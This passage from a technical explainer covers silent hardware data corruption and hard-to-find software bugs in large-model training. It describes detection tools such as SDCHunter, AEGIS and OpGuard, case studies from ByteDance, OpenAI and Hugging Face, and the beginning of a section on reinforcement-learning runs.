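A processor can multiply two numbers wrongly and continue without reporting an error. This is the usual form of silent data corruption (SDC). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* recounts an early public estimate from Google of about one SDC event every week or two while it trained its first Gemini models. Those models date from 2023 and ran on Google's own chips. Most of the detailed evidence since then comes from ByteDance.

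### How a wrong answer gets past the checks

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. As Altenbernd and colleagues explain, these are usually enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. They protect the data while it is in memory, but they don't check the arithmetic that produced it. Suppose a processor multiplies 6 by 7, and a defective circuit gets one bit of the answer wrong, producing 58 (111010 in binary) instead of 42 (101010). The memory computes its extra bits from 58, so it detects no error when the number is read back.

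Some defects are present when the chip leaves the factory and escape the manufacturer's tests, while others develop as the chip ages. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they cause errors: a wire can be stuck at 0 or 1, or a signal can become slightly slower. The processor reads each result at a fixed tick of its clock, so if the signal is late, it reads the wrong value. Whether the signal is late depends on the voltage, the temperature and the numbers involved, since different numbers use different paths through the circuit. A processor can therefore give a million correct results before it gives a wrong one.

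Zheng and colleagues compared defective processors with healthy ones and found no telltale difference in error reports, performance counters, clock speeds, temperature limits or counts of memory errors. None of these indicators involves repeating a calculation to check the answer. One defective processor took 50 times as long as normal to do 64-bit arithmetic, which an engineer could have noticed, but most showed no such sign.

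ByteDance's engineers disagree about whether memory can be a source of silent errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out in their cases because error-correcting codes protect it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample at the same company. One bit of a stored value changed between the forward and backward passes. The memory should have repaired a single flipped bit, but it reported no error.

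### Ten runs from one checkpoint

The ten runs that ByteDance's engineers started from one checkpoint, mentioned earlier, went as follows:

| Runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Similar loss spikes |
| 3 and 4 | Normal |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 | Spikes at completely different steps |
| 7 and 10 | Normal |

The first two runs had the same starting point and produced similar spikes, which suggested bad data or a programming error. Runs 3 and 4 started with the same parameters and code but did not repeat the spike, as they should have if the data or an ordinary bug had been enough to cause it. The later spikes came at other steps, which also ruled out any particular batch as the cause. The remaining possible differences between runs were the timing of operations and the behaviour of the hardware.

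The gradients also contained large, random values, which the engineers took as a sign of faulty arithmetic circuits. They stopped training, tested the affected machines offline and confirmed that one had a defective processor. They needed the test to identify the cause because a race condition in the code could have produced the same pattern of spikes.

The case also shows how little engineers can learn from two runs. If each run had a 60 percent chance of a spike, there would be a 36 percent chance that both spiked, which would make the fault look like a repeatable bug, and a 16 percent chance that neither did, which would make the original spike look like a passing glitch. A team that stopped after two runs would be misled about half the time.

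### A wrong count that looked like a bug

Hardware errors can also crash a program in a way that looks like a software fault. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software counts how many tokens go to each expert, reserves memory for them, and sorts the tokens into that memory. In one ByteDance job, a processor corrupted this count.

Suppose four tokens go to two experts, two each, but the processor miscounts them as three and two. The next operation tries to split four rows of data into groups of three and two, and the program stops with a shape error because the sizes don't match. The error message points to the line that splits the data, but that line is correct. Making the CPU wait for each operation to finish helps locate ordinary crashes, but it wouldn't help here because the miscount raised no error.

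In a similar case, a processor got the remainder of a division wrong. The resulting token number wasn't in the vocabulary, so the program crashed when it tried to look it up. After such a crash, engineers who saved the inputs can repeat the preceding operations on another machine. If the result is correct there, they have a reason to test the hardware before spending days on the code.

### Twenty-three defective processors

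Zheng and colleagues examined 23 processors with confirmed defects. Thirteen had disrupted training jobs, and ten had failed offline tests that used real training work. The study also gives the age at which faults appeared:

| When the fault appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

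The shares are rough because the numbers are small, but they suggest that testing machines only when they are new is not enough. The manufacturer's analysis points to electrical resistance that drifts under repeated heavy use. Once a processor starts making errors, they typically become more frequent.

Generic tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective processors. A common stress test caught 20 percent, hardware diagnostic tools caught 30 percent, and a method that searches for inputs especially likely to reveal defects caught 37.5 percent. ByteDance had earlier reported 70 percent for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, while Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. They attribute the low figure to selection, since all eight had passed strict tests before joining the cluster. Repeating such tests on processors already in use adds little, because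 those processors have already passed them.

The kind of operation matters too. Only four of the 23 processors first showed an error in plain matrix multiplication, which stress tests typically repeat. Four others did so in a mixture-of-experts routine, three in attention, and the remaining twelve in six other kinds of operation. Zheng and colleagues tested the four with matrix-multiplication errors in several number formats:

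| Processor | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

FP64 is a 64-bit format, TF32 is a less precise variant of FP32, and INT8 holds 8-bit whole numbers. Training in BF16 still uses FP32 for many sums and parameter updates, so three of the four processors could have corrupted such a run. All four would have passed if the team had tested them by multiplying BF16 matrices, as a team that trains in BF16 might naturally do.

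The errors also depend on the input values. Lei and colleagues studied a processor that should have returned −8.58 × 10²⁰ for one entry of a matrix product. Occasionally it returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only in certain ranges. They also trained a small model 50 times on this processor, and the loss differed in only one run.

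### How many replays it takes

Engineers can turn the earlier replay formula around to find how many replays give a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that shows in a fraction $p$ of them:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of replays with an error | Replays for 95% confidence | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
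| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 weeks |

This makes a search by halving much less attractive. Engineers doing such a search replay the work on half of the machines. If an error appears, they keep that half, and otherwise they keep the other. With 1,024 machines, they need ten rounds, each of which takes one replay if the fault appears every time.

If a fault shows in 1 percent of replays, a clean result means little until engineers have run hundreds of them. Even with 300 replays per round, a test of the half containing the defective machine misses the fault one time in 20. The machine is in the tested half about half the time, so each round has a 2.5 percent chance of discarding it, and all ten rounds succeed only 78 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would take up to about 460 replays per round. Rounds that find an error can stop early, so the whole search would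 take roughly 2,800 replays, or two days. If the fault showed in only 0.01 percent of replays, the search would take more than six months.

Replaying both halves side by side until one fails is quicker, taking about 1,000 replays for the 1 percent fault. But if engineers can check each machine's results separately, a single failure identifies the defective machine, after 100 replays on average.

Zheng and colleagues estimate how much computing it takes to find a defective processor by replaying a job on different groups of machines, as ByteRobust does. If the fault appears 1 percent of the time, the search uses 2.9 percent as much computing as the full training run. If it appears 0.01 percent of the time, the search uses 2.9 times as much as the full run.

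The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over time, but real errors often aren't. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, one faulty machine trained correctly for about 450 steps before its first error. Lei and colleagues saw errors recur after intervals of seconds to days. One of their processors passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later. Replays done in a single session may all fall within a period without errors, so the numbers in the table are best read as minimums.

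### SDCHunter: comparing copies after an alarm

ByteDance's SDCHunter checks groups of machines separately. It relies on deterministic replay and works in two phases, which the sixteen-processor example can illustrate.

In the first phase, the software divides the copies of the model into two sets and gives both the same batches. It computes a short fingerprint of the data that each pipeline stage passes to the next. Suppose g5, in stage 2 of copy A, makes an error. The fingerprints of copies A and B agree after stage 1 but differ after stage 2, so the fault must be in stage 2 of one of the copies, on g4, g5, g6 or g7. Two results don't show which copy is wrong, so the software runs a third copy on spare machines known to be healthy. This copy agrees with B, and the engineers remove the suspect machines and resume training.

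In the second phase, which is offline, the software replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time recording a fingerprint of every intermediate result. The earliest mismatch is in g5's half of a matrix product, before g5 adds it to g4's half. This location identifies both the processor and the operation. Engineers then repeat that operation many times to confirm the defect.

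Because fingerprinting every result is so slow, SDCHunter leaves it to the second phase. The first phase takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Finding the exact processor takes up to another hour, but training can continue in the meantime. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective processors, and offline diagnosis took under an hour instead of several days.

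The paper also reports that SDCHunter detected every confirmed defective processor in a test on real cases. The test could not include defective processors that no method, including SDCHunter, had ever caught, which makes the result less impressive. SDCHunter detected 91 percent of artificial errors, after three steps on average.

Some of the processors SDCHunter found made errors in only 0.000001 percent of replays, yet the first phase lasts fewer than 100 steps. If each replay were a full step, a fault that rare would almost never appear during that phase. Each replay was probably a much smaller part of a step, but the paper doesn't say so.

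SDCHunter's main limitation is that it starts only after something has gone visibly wrong. It also needs at least one healthy copy for comparison. In mixture-of-experts models, it can't read some of the data that experts exchange, because the software combines that exchange with the computation.

### AEGIS: checking while training runs

AEGIS, another ByteDance system, looks for errors during training without waiting for an alarm. Lei and colleagues use a sensor to make quick checks and a verifier to confirm them later.

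One of the sensor's checks uses a shortcut for matrix multiplication. Suppose the processor computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The sensor can get the same totals without computing the full product. It adds up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, then multiplies the first matrix by those two numbers: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the processor had written 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch would show which row was wrong. For large matrices, the check takes far less work than the multiplication.

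Rounding results to BF16 makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, and these differences can hide real errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tried checks of this kind on faulty machines and found them unreliable. AEGIS adds up the FP32 results inside the processor, before they are rounded to BF16. In tests with artificial errors, this allowed it to detect errors roughly 10,000 times smaller.

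A similar check works for attention. The weights a token gives to other tokens add up to 1, so the gradients that attention passes back to the value vectors (the information it collects from each token) must have the same total as the gradients it received. If the totals differ, the calculation went wrong.

The sensor's other method uses computation that training already repeats. To save memory, many runs discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. The two results should be identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints.

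When a checksum looks suspicious, the sensor saves the relevant row and the verifier repeats the calculation, mostly while the processor would otherwise be waiting for another pipeline stage. AEGIS reports an error only if the repeated result differs from the original in at least one bit.

ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million processor-hours of training. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty processors and slowed training by 0.86 percent. That is one incident per 1.9 million processor-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 processors. The rate is close to Google's estimate for Gemini, though the hardware was different and the agreement may be a coincidence. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The other 15 would probably not have triggered an alarm for SDCHunter to respond to.

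Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty processors. That is plausible, but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

In a separate test, engineers ran a training task ten times on each of the eight machines. AEGIS also detected errors on all eight, though no single check did. The comparison of repeated work found 12 of the 18 production incidents, partly because the team ran the checksums on only a sample of operations to save time. Running them on every operation would have slowed training by about 1.6 to 2.4 percent.

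AEGIS missed one faulty processor that the team knows of, because the error occurred in a part of the model that the checks didn't cover. AEGIS also issues a warning when one rank's checksum differs greatly from its peers'. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from processors with reproducible faults, six came from a single suspicious processor in which no offline tool could find a fault, and three were apparently false alarms early in training.

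AEGIS may also miss processors that are consistently wrong, because it compares two calculations on the same processor. If that processor always gave the same wrong answer to the same input, the results would match and AEGIS would report nothing. All the faults it found were intermittent, but that could be partly because it is best at finding those. Zheng and colleagues found processors that were wrong in every replay, and SDCHunter can catch them because it compares different processors.

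A mismatch doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault either. One AEGIS alarm came from a bug in the training software that overwrote memory it shouldn't have. In another case, the evidence for a hardware fault was unusually clear. The wrong entries in a large matrix formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four. Engineers added an instruction to record which part of the processor had computed each wrong entry, and it was always execution unit 94. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong answers for inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled correctly.

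### What the errors do to a model

Four studies have measured the damage, one with real faulty machines and three with artificial errors:

| Study | Source of the errors | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* | 15 real faulty machines | 7 billion parameters | Usually little visible effect, but one model ruined |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Flipped bits in matrix multiplications | 1.3 billion | About 30 to 40 steps of progress lost per fault |
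| Tyagi and colleagues | Error patterns from a simulated processor | 355 million | 57 to 76 percent of runs ended unharmed |
| Xia and colleagues | Brief errors in the forward pass | About 130 million | The largest jumps didn't do the most lasting harm |

The 15 real machines had failed a cloud provider's tests. When researchers trained a model from scratch on each, the worst machine added an error equal to 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. In a large run with 100 copies of the model, averaging would reduce that to about 0.05 percent. The machine that trained correctly for 450 steps drifted from a healthy machine's result about as fast as the others after its first error. The researchers infer that the speed of the drift depends mostly on the training process and much less on how many errors a machine makes.

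Fine-tuning was riskier. On one set of questions, the loss spiked on several faulty machines. Most of the models recovered, but one spiked near the end of training and scored zero, compared with 90.8 percent for a model trained on a healthy machine. On a different set of questions, none of the machines caused a spike, so a machine that does no visible harm in one job can still ruin the model in another.

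Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's size, had a measurable effect on the final loss. Errors in the backward pass did far more damage than errors in the forward pass. In their longest test, they injected a fault about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, and each model finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind one trained without faults. They deliberately chose severe faults in the most sensitive operations, so a typical fault probably does less harm.

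They also tried a remedy in which the software repeated a step when its update was suddenly much larger than usual. This brought the final loss back to normal and slowed training by about 1 percent. However, the researchers switched the faults off during the repeat, whereas a defective processor might make another error.

Tyagi and colleagues used more realistic errors. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 processor, recorded the error patterns that escaped its built-in checks, and reproduced them in 7,664 complete training runs on 16 processors. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, and counted a run as unharmed if it finished within 1 percent of normal. For the smaller of their two models, the results were:

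| Outcome | FP16 | BF16 | FP8 (an 8-bit format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmed | 72% | 67% | 58% |
| Finished with changed perplexity | 11% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Crashed | 17% | 27% | 42% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never finished with hidden damage, which may be preferable, since engineers notice a crash. The paper attributes the pattern to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats. That may be right for FP8, but BF16 has a much wider range than FP16, so something else must explain why BF16 runs crashed more often than FP16 runs.

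When errors occurred in at most 1 percent of steps, the final perplexity was normal. Even with an error at every step, the typical FP16 run finished with a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without errors, but the worst 5 percent finished at 192 or higher. Some models with normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests, so a normal final loss doesn't rule out damage.

The studies agree that most errors have little visible effect, that the parameters can drift while the loss looks normal, and that a few faults cause most of the harm. They disagree about where errors are most dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, but Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in a layer's output were among the most harmful and that errors in the parameter gradients had little effect. This may be partly because Tyagi's team averaged those gradients over 16 processors,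 while Altenbernd's team used one. The size and shape of the injected errors also differed.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a large run, in which one defective processor works among thousands of healthy ones for months. The real faulty machines caused no loss spikes when they trained models from scratch, but a defective processor repeatedly caused them in ByteDance's ten runs. The researchers who tested the faulty machines suggest that their models may have been too small or their runs too short. Ordinary small models also have no experts, so they can't reproduce a crash caused by a wrong token count. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplication, but only four of ByteDance's 23 defective processors first went wrong there.

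## Software errors that corrupt training without stopping it

A programming error, like a defective processor, can damage a model without any obvious sign. The error may be in the training program, its libraries or the kernels they call, and engineers often have to look for it long after it first corrupted a calculation.

### GPT-4.5: the explanation with the fewest votes

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers kept investigating a rare crash, one of several unsolved problems in the run. The problems had different symptoms, so they looked like separate bugs. The team voted on the likely cause, and according to machine-made notes from Deciphr AI, the correct answer, an error in the function PyTorch uses to add up numbers, came last. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* names the function as `torch.sum` and describes silent errors in the results, so the bug probably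 also corrupted calculations without causing a crash.

The vote was reasonable, because `torch.sum` is so widely used that an error in its ordinary use would have been found long ago. But a team member said in the recording that the run mostly used kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, and used PyTorch's own operations only in corner cases. An engineer who read through the code noticed that the run was taking a branch that most users probably never reach, so the function's good record was weak evidence that this branch worked correctly.

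Several symptoms at once can suggest a single cause, depending on how common bugs are. Suppose three independent bugs each have a 10 percent chance of being present in a run. All three occur together only 0.1 percent of the time, so a single error that explains every symptom is more likely even if its own chance is 1 percent. If each bug has a 50 percent chance, all three occur together 12.5 percent of the time, and separate causes become more likely. GPT-4.5 was closer to the second case, since the team expected any new run to start with bugs.

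The engineers corrected the faulty line, and the seemingly unrelated problems disappeared together. This is good evidence that the line caused them all, because changing one summation shouldn't fix unrelated bugs. The crash was rare, though, so the run had to continue for thousands of steps before its absence was strong evidence. OpenAI has not published logs of the incident, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong sums affected the model before the fix.

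### ByteDance: damage from the step before

The race condition that first changed the loss by 0.00001 occurred while ByteDance was training a model for images and text on about a thousand processors. It was in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding layer. When a token occurs several times in a batch, this kernel has to add the gradients from all those places into a single row.

In the simplest kind of race, two threads update the same row, which starts at 0. One has to add 3 and the other 5, so the total should be 8. If both read the 0 before either has written its result, the row ends up as 3 or 5, depending on which thread writes last. ByteDance's kernel damaged only a few rows, and only with rare patterns of tokens. As Zhou and colleagues reconstruct it, the error then spread in three stages:

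1. In the backward pass of step 3080, one processor computed a wrong gradient for a few entries.
2. The optimiser applied that gradient, which left wrong values in the processor's share of the embedding table.
3. In the forward pass of step 3081, the model read the damaged rows, and the error reached most of the processors before the loss visibly diverged.

The paper is inconsistent about the first symptom. Its narrative describes a gradient-norm alarm after more than 3,000 steps, but its tables list a jump in the loss with a normal gradient norm. At step 3081, the gradient norm differed from the correct run's by less than 0.000002, so neither the loss nor the gradient norm could have triggered a useful alarm at the start.

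Expert engineers spent five days repeating experiments, switching settings on and off, and swapping kernels. They concentrated on the forward pass of the step where the symptom appeared, but the race condition had occurred in the previous backward pass. Swapping kernels was also an unreliable test because changing any kernel can alter the timing and temporarily hide a race.

The same bug returned in a later run, around step 1535. This time the engineers used OpGuard, ByteDance's tool for comparing a suspect run with a reference run. An early version of the tool couldn't observe the faulty kernel directly, so it reported the first operation that read the damaged embedding table. The table had been correct in the previous forward pass, so the damage must have occurred in the backward pass or the optimiser's update. The engineers added one line of code that intervened in the embedding gradient,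 and repeated runs then gave matching results. One more targeted test identified the faulty kernel.

As with GPT-4.5, the error was in PyTorch itself, in a branch of code that ran only when the kernel had at most 3,072 entries to process. It had been there for seven years.

### SmolLM3: a larger model that learned too little

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 processors for nearly a month. Its 2025 guide, *The Smol Training Playbook*, describes several problems before the run became stable. The first launch was too slow, partly because of the data loader, so the team replaced the loader with one from an earlier project. Training speed recovered, but the loss became noisier.

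The team remembered a shuffling bug from a few years before, so they checked the order in which the new loader read the data rather than blaming the model. The loader was reading the pieces of each document one after another, so a single long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The team reshuffled the data on each machine, which took about an hour, and relaunched the run.

The run looked sound for two days. Then, at around 1 trillion tokens, the team tested a checkpoint of SmolLM3 and found that it did worse than SmolLM2, its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, had done at the same point. SmolLM3 was larger and had a better data mixture, so it should have been ahead. Its loss was falling and its scores were rising, but too slowly. Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints for comparison, the team would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

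The team had already tested the changes to the model's design and data in small trial runs, so it turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism. Each copy of SmolLM3 needed two processors, whereas SmolLM2 had fit on one. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a higher loss throughout and lower scores.

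That narrowed the search to one part of the code. By comparing parameters from the two kinds of run, the team found that both ranks had started their random-number generators from the same seed. Each rank fills its half of a matrix with random starting values, so the halves began as copies:

| | First half, on rank 0 | Second half, on rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 0.3, −1.2 | 0.3, −1.2 |
| Different seeds | 0.3, −1.2 | 0.8, 0.1 |

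Training may not separate units that start as identical copies on different ranks. Suppose two ranks each hold one such unit, with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4. An input of 2 gives both units an activation of 1. If the gradient at the output is 1, both outgoing weights get a gradient of 1, and both incoming weights get 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The optimiser therefore makes the same changes to both units, so they are still identical at the next step.

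If every unit in a layer has a duplicate, the layer can do little more than one half as wide. Hugging Face reports that the starting values were correlated and that this slowed learning, but it doesn't say that the halves stayed identical. Lasting duplication would fit the fact that the 3-billion-parameter model performed much like one with 1.7 billion.

The team fixed the error by adding the rank's number to the seed. When they repeated the comparison, the runs with and without tensor parallelism matched in both loss and scores. Two more runs at 3 billion parameters, one with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's, also came out in the expected order. This is the best-supported diagnosis of the three, because the team changed one factor at a time and checked that the fix removed the gap.

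The team found the cause less than a day after noticing the gap. It then restarted training from the beginning, discarding two days of work on 384 processors, or roughly 18,000 processor-hours. The discarded work covered about 9 percent of the planned 11 trillion tokens. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

### How OpGuard finds the first difference

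The seed error changed SmolLM3's results enough for engineers to detect it by comparing whole runs. ByteDance's race condition had too small an effect for that, so engineers needed a comparison within a single training step. OpGuard makes this comparison by recording fingerprints of the tensors that enter and leave each operation in the model, such as a normalisation or an attention block.

To choose which tensors to compare, OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps, traces their operations, and picks the points where any correct version of the model must produce the same tensor. Comparing only the results of whole steps or layers would leave too much code to search. Comparing every temporary value would produce many harmless differences, because two correct programs can combine or rearrange their internal work.

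The fingerprint uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. For a tensor containing the three binary numbers 1011, 0110 and 1100, applying XOR to each column of bits gives 0001. If a fault changes the second number to 0111, the result becomes 0000, so even a small change produces a visible mismatch.

The method misses some errors. Swapping two of the numbers leaves the fingerprint at 0001, and so does flipping the last bit in two of them, because the changes cancel. The real fingerprint has 32 bits, so a random corruption goes undetected about once in 4 billion cases, but an error that only puts rows in the wrong order always goes undetected. Zhou and colleagues accept this because XOR is fast, and engineers who suspect such an error can save the full tensors from a short section.

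OpGuard then pairs the records from the two runs. Their order may differ slightly, and one run may combine two operations that the other performs separately. OpGuard first matches operations that can't be confused with others nearby and uses them as fixed points. Between these points, it pairs records with the same operation, tensor shape, number format and rank, keeping them in order and leaving a record unpaired if it has no counterpart in the other run.

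Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the tensors at the paired points of one run and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ those of the other. OpGuard looks for the largest $k$ for which

$$a_1=b_1,\quad a_2=b_2,\quad \dots,\quad a_k=b_k$$

with every bit equal. The two runs are identical up to point $k$, and point $k+1$ is the first difference. With invented fingerprints, a comparison of one mixture-of-experts layer might look like this:

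| Operation | Reference run | Suspect run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send tokens to experts | 5c | 5c | Match |
| Normalise | 91 | 91 | Match |
| Combine the experts' results | 3b | 7f | First difference |
| Next layer's attention | 12 | c4 | Different because its input was different |

An engineer would start with the code that combines the results. The later mismatch needs no separate explanation.

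Zhou and colleagues tested how much this precision contributes by weakening OpGuard and checking how often it still pointed to the same operation in 20 production cases:

| Version of OpGuard | Cases with the same answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum instead of XOR | 14 |
| No control of harmless variation; ignores differences below 0.00001 | 10 |
| No control of harmless variation; ignores differences below 0.001 | 7 |
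| Only 40 measuring points, placed by hand | 2 |

Engineers who save a few well-chosen tensors and compare them approximately may therefore detect that something is wrong but search the wrong part of the code. In its usual mode, OpGuard skips operations that the engineers trust, which helps limit the added time to 25 to 45 percent per step. Checking every operation adds about 80 to 95 percent.

### The 20 production cases

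The 20 cases are all those to which ByteDance's engineers had applied OpGuard for debugging. Grouped by cause, they show how many different mistakes can produce a similar loss curve:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results that depended on timing or varied between repeats | 7 | A kernel read shared memory before another thread had finished writing |
| Two implementations that computed slightly different things | 4 | Two programs rounded to BF16 at different points |
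| Activations recomputed wrongly in the backward pass | 2 | The code left out a matrix transpose |
| Overwritten training state | 2 | Validation changed tensors that training used again |
| A wrong starting value or data layout | 2 | The embedding of a padding token should have been zero |
| Defective hardware | 2 | A processor flipped a bit when routing tokens |
| A different network layout | 1 | Sums combined in a different order |

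At least the last case was harmless, and some of the differences between implementations may have been deliberate, so not all 20 entries in the table are bugs that harmed models.

Others could do real damage. In one case, two variables had the same name, and loading a checkpoint reset the optimiser's step counter to zero. Adam uses this counter $t$ to enlarge or shrink updates early in training, when its running averages are still filling up. It multiplies the update by

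$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

Late in a run this factor is practically 1, but at $t=1$, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, it is about 2.2. A reset counter would therefore make the first update after the restart more than twice as large as it should be, even though the parameters and running averages were correct. An engineer who saw only the loss jump after a restart might easily have blamed the data.

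In 13 of the 20 cases, the first difference appeared in step 1, and in 12 the engineers used a smaller version of the job. So if engineers have a suitable reference run, they can detect many of these errors with a short test before the main run begins. The embedding race and a few other errors took longer runs to detect because they depended on rare data or timing.

Zhou and colleagues give diagnosis times for 11 cases. Engineers working by hand took between 4 hours and 14 days per case, with a median of 4 days and a total of 52 days. With OpGuard, they took between 5 and 30 minutes per case, with a median of 5 minutes and a total of less than two hours. The 14-day case was one of the two hardware faults.

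Those totals differ by a factor of about 650, but they measure different things, so the ratio doesn't show how much faster OpGuard is. The manual time runs from the opening of a ticket until someone had found the cause and proposed a fix, including nights, waiting and failed experiments. The OpGuard time is the engineers' own estimate of how long it took to open the display, inspect the first difference and confirm that it matched the faulty code. It leaves out the time spent choosing a reference run and replaying both runs.

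The replay can take much longer than the inspection. If a step normally takes ten seconds and OpGuard slows it by 28 percent, replaying 3,080 steps takes eleven hours. Engineers who knew roughly when the error occurred could start from a checkpoint 100 steps before it and cut the replay to 21 minutes.

The cases were also hard, because engineers used OpGuard only on problems that quicker methods hadn't solved. In the embedding case, according to the paper's introduction, they had already spent five days without progress, so the recorded manual time may not be for a diagnosis completed by hand. OpGuard probably saves days on cases like these, but measuring how many would require timing both OpGuard and manual diagnosis from the first alarm.

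OpGuard did less well on ten reported bugs in public software, where it located eight precisely. In one of the other two, a change to how the input was prepared had altered the data before the first operation the two versions shared. OpGuard could report only that operation, which was correct.

### When the reference run is wrong too

If both runs make the same mistake in the same place, their tensors match, and OpGuard counts the wrong values as part of the identical stretch. What it can find therefore depends on the reference run:

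| Reference run | Cases | Errors that both runs would share |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the suspect run | 9 | Any error that gives the same result every time |
| The same code with one setting changed | 5 | Errors that the setting doesn't affect |
| A different training program | 4 | Errors in libraries or assumptions common to both |
| An earlier stable version | 2 | Errors older than that version |

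Engineers exposed the embedding race by comparing a run with a repeat of itself, since the race didn't happen the same way twice. An older version of ByteDance's training code would have been a poor reference because the faulty PyTorch kernel was seven years old, and the older code would probably have used it too. A repeat run would have reproduced the missing transpose, so engineers exposed that bug by switching off the recomputation that contained it.

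The `torch.sum` error raises the same problem, because a second training program might have called the same function and taken the same rare branch. A reference run with a separate summation kernel would have been a better test.

A reference run that differs more from the run being tested shares fewer of its errors but is harder to interpret. Some of ByteDance's comparisons involved programs that differed by more than 10,000 lines. OpGuard could still identify where their results first diverged, but not which program was right, so someone had to know what the model was supposed to compute.

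TTrace, an earlier tool, compares a distributed run with a trusted version of the same model on a single processor. It is well suited to finding errors in the code that splits a model across processors, because the reference run doesn't use that code. It ignores differences below a tolerance, which it sets by making small changes to the computation and measuring how much the results change.

Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on their 20 cases. Only four had a version that could run on one processor, so they supplied a reference run on several processors for the rest. TTrace detected 11 of the 20 errors, but on average it narrowed each one down only to about seven parts of the model and 46 kernels. It missed the smallest corruptions and intermittent races. The test put TTrace at a disadvantage because engineers had chosen OpGuard for these cases, and most of them lacked the kind of reference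 run that TTrace was designed for.

TrainCheck needs no second run when a failure occurs. It learns rules that training normally follows, much like the rules about internal state that Jiang and Huang describe, and checks them during the run. Two of OpGuard's developers also worked on TrainCheck. TrainCheck can raise an alarm early but isn't designed to find the cause. OpGuard can then start from that alarm and look for the first wrong operation. TrainCheck can also inherit errors, since it may treat a fault's effects as normal if every run it learns from has that fault.

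Something similar probably happened with SmolLM3. The trial runs at 3 billion parameters also used tensor parallelism, so they presumably had the same seed error. Comparing them with one another could still show which design was better. Hugging Face recalls that their results made sense, so nobody had thought to test tensor parallelism separately.

OpGuard would not obviously have helped engineers find the faulty seeds. It would have found no difference between two runs with the same faulty seeds. If one run had correct seeds, OpGuard would have reported a mismatch in the very first parameters, but any two healthy runs with different seeds would also show such a mismatch. Engineers normally load the same checkpoint into both runs before comparing them, which would have removed the difference. A more direct check would look for ranks whose parameters are identical when they should differ.

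The comparison with SmolLM2 exposed the error, though it was crude by OpGuard's standards. SmolLM2 differed in size, design and data mixture, and its test scores couldn't show where the error was. But it had been trained without tensor parallelism, so it couldn't have had the same bug.

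## Failures peculiar to reinforcement-learning runs

In nearly all the runs described so far, the model learned from text that existed before training began. Engineers call this stage pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows it, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and learns from its own answers. One step has four parts:

1. A generating program, built for speed, runs the model and writes several answers to each problem.
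2. A checker, or another model, gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A training program recomputes the probability of every token in the answers. It then changes the parameters so that good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely.
4. The generating program loads the new parameters.

A bad update can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the damaged model writes the data for the next step. Replaying a step also takes more preparation, because engineers have to save the model's answers along with the checkpoint. Even slight differences in the probabilities the model computes may lead it to write different answers during the replay.

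A common method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

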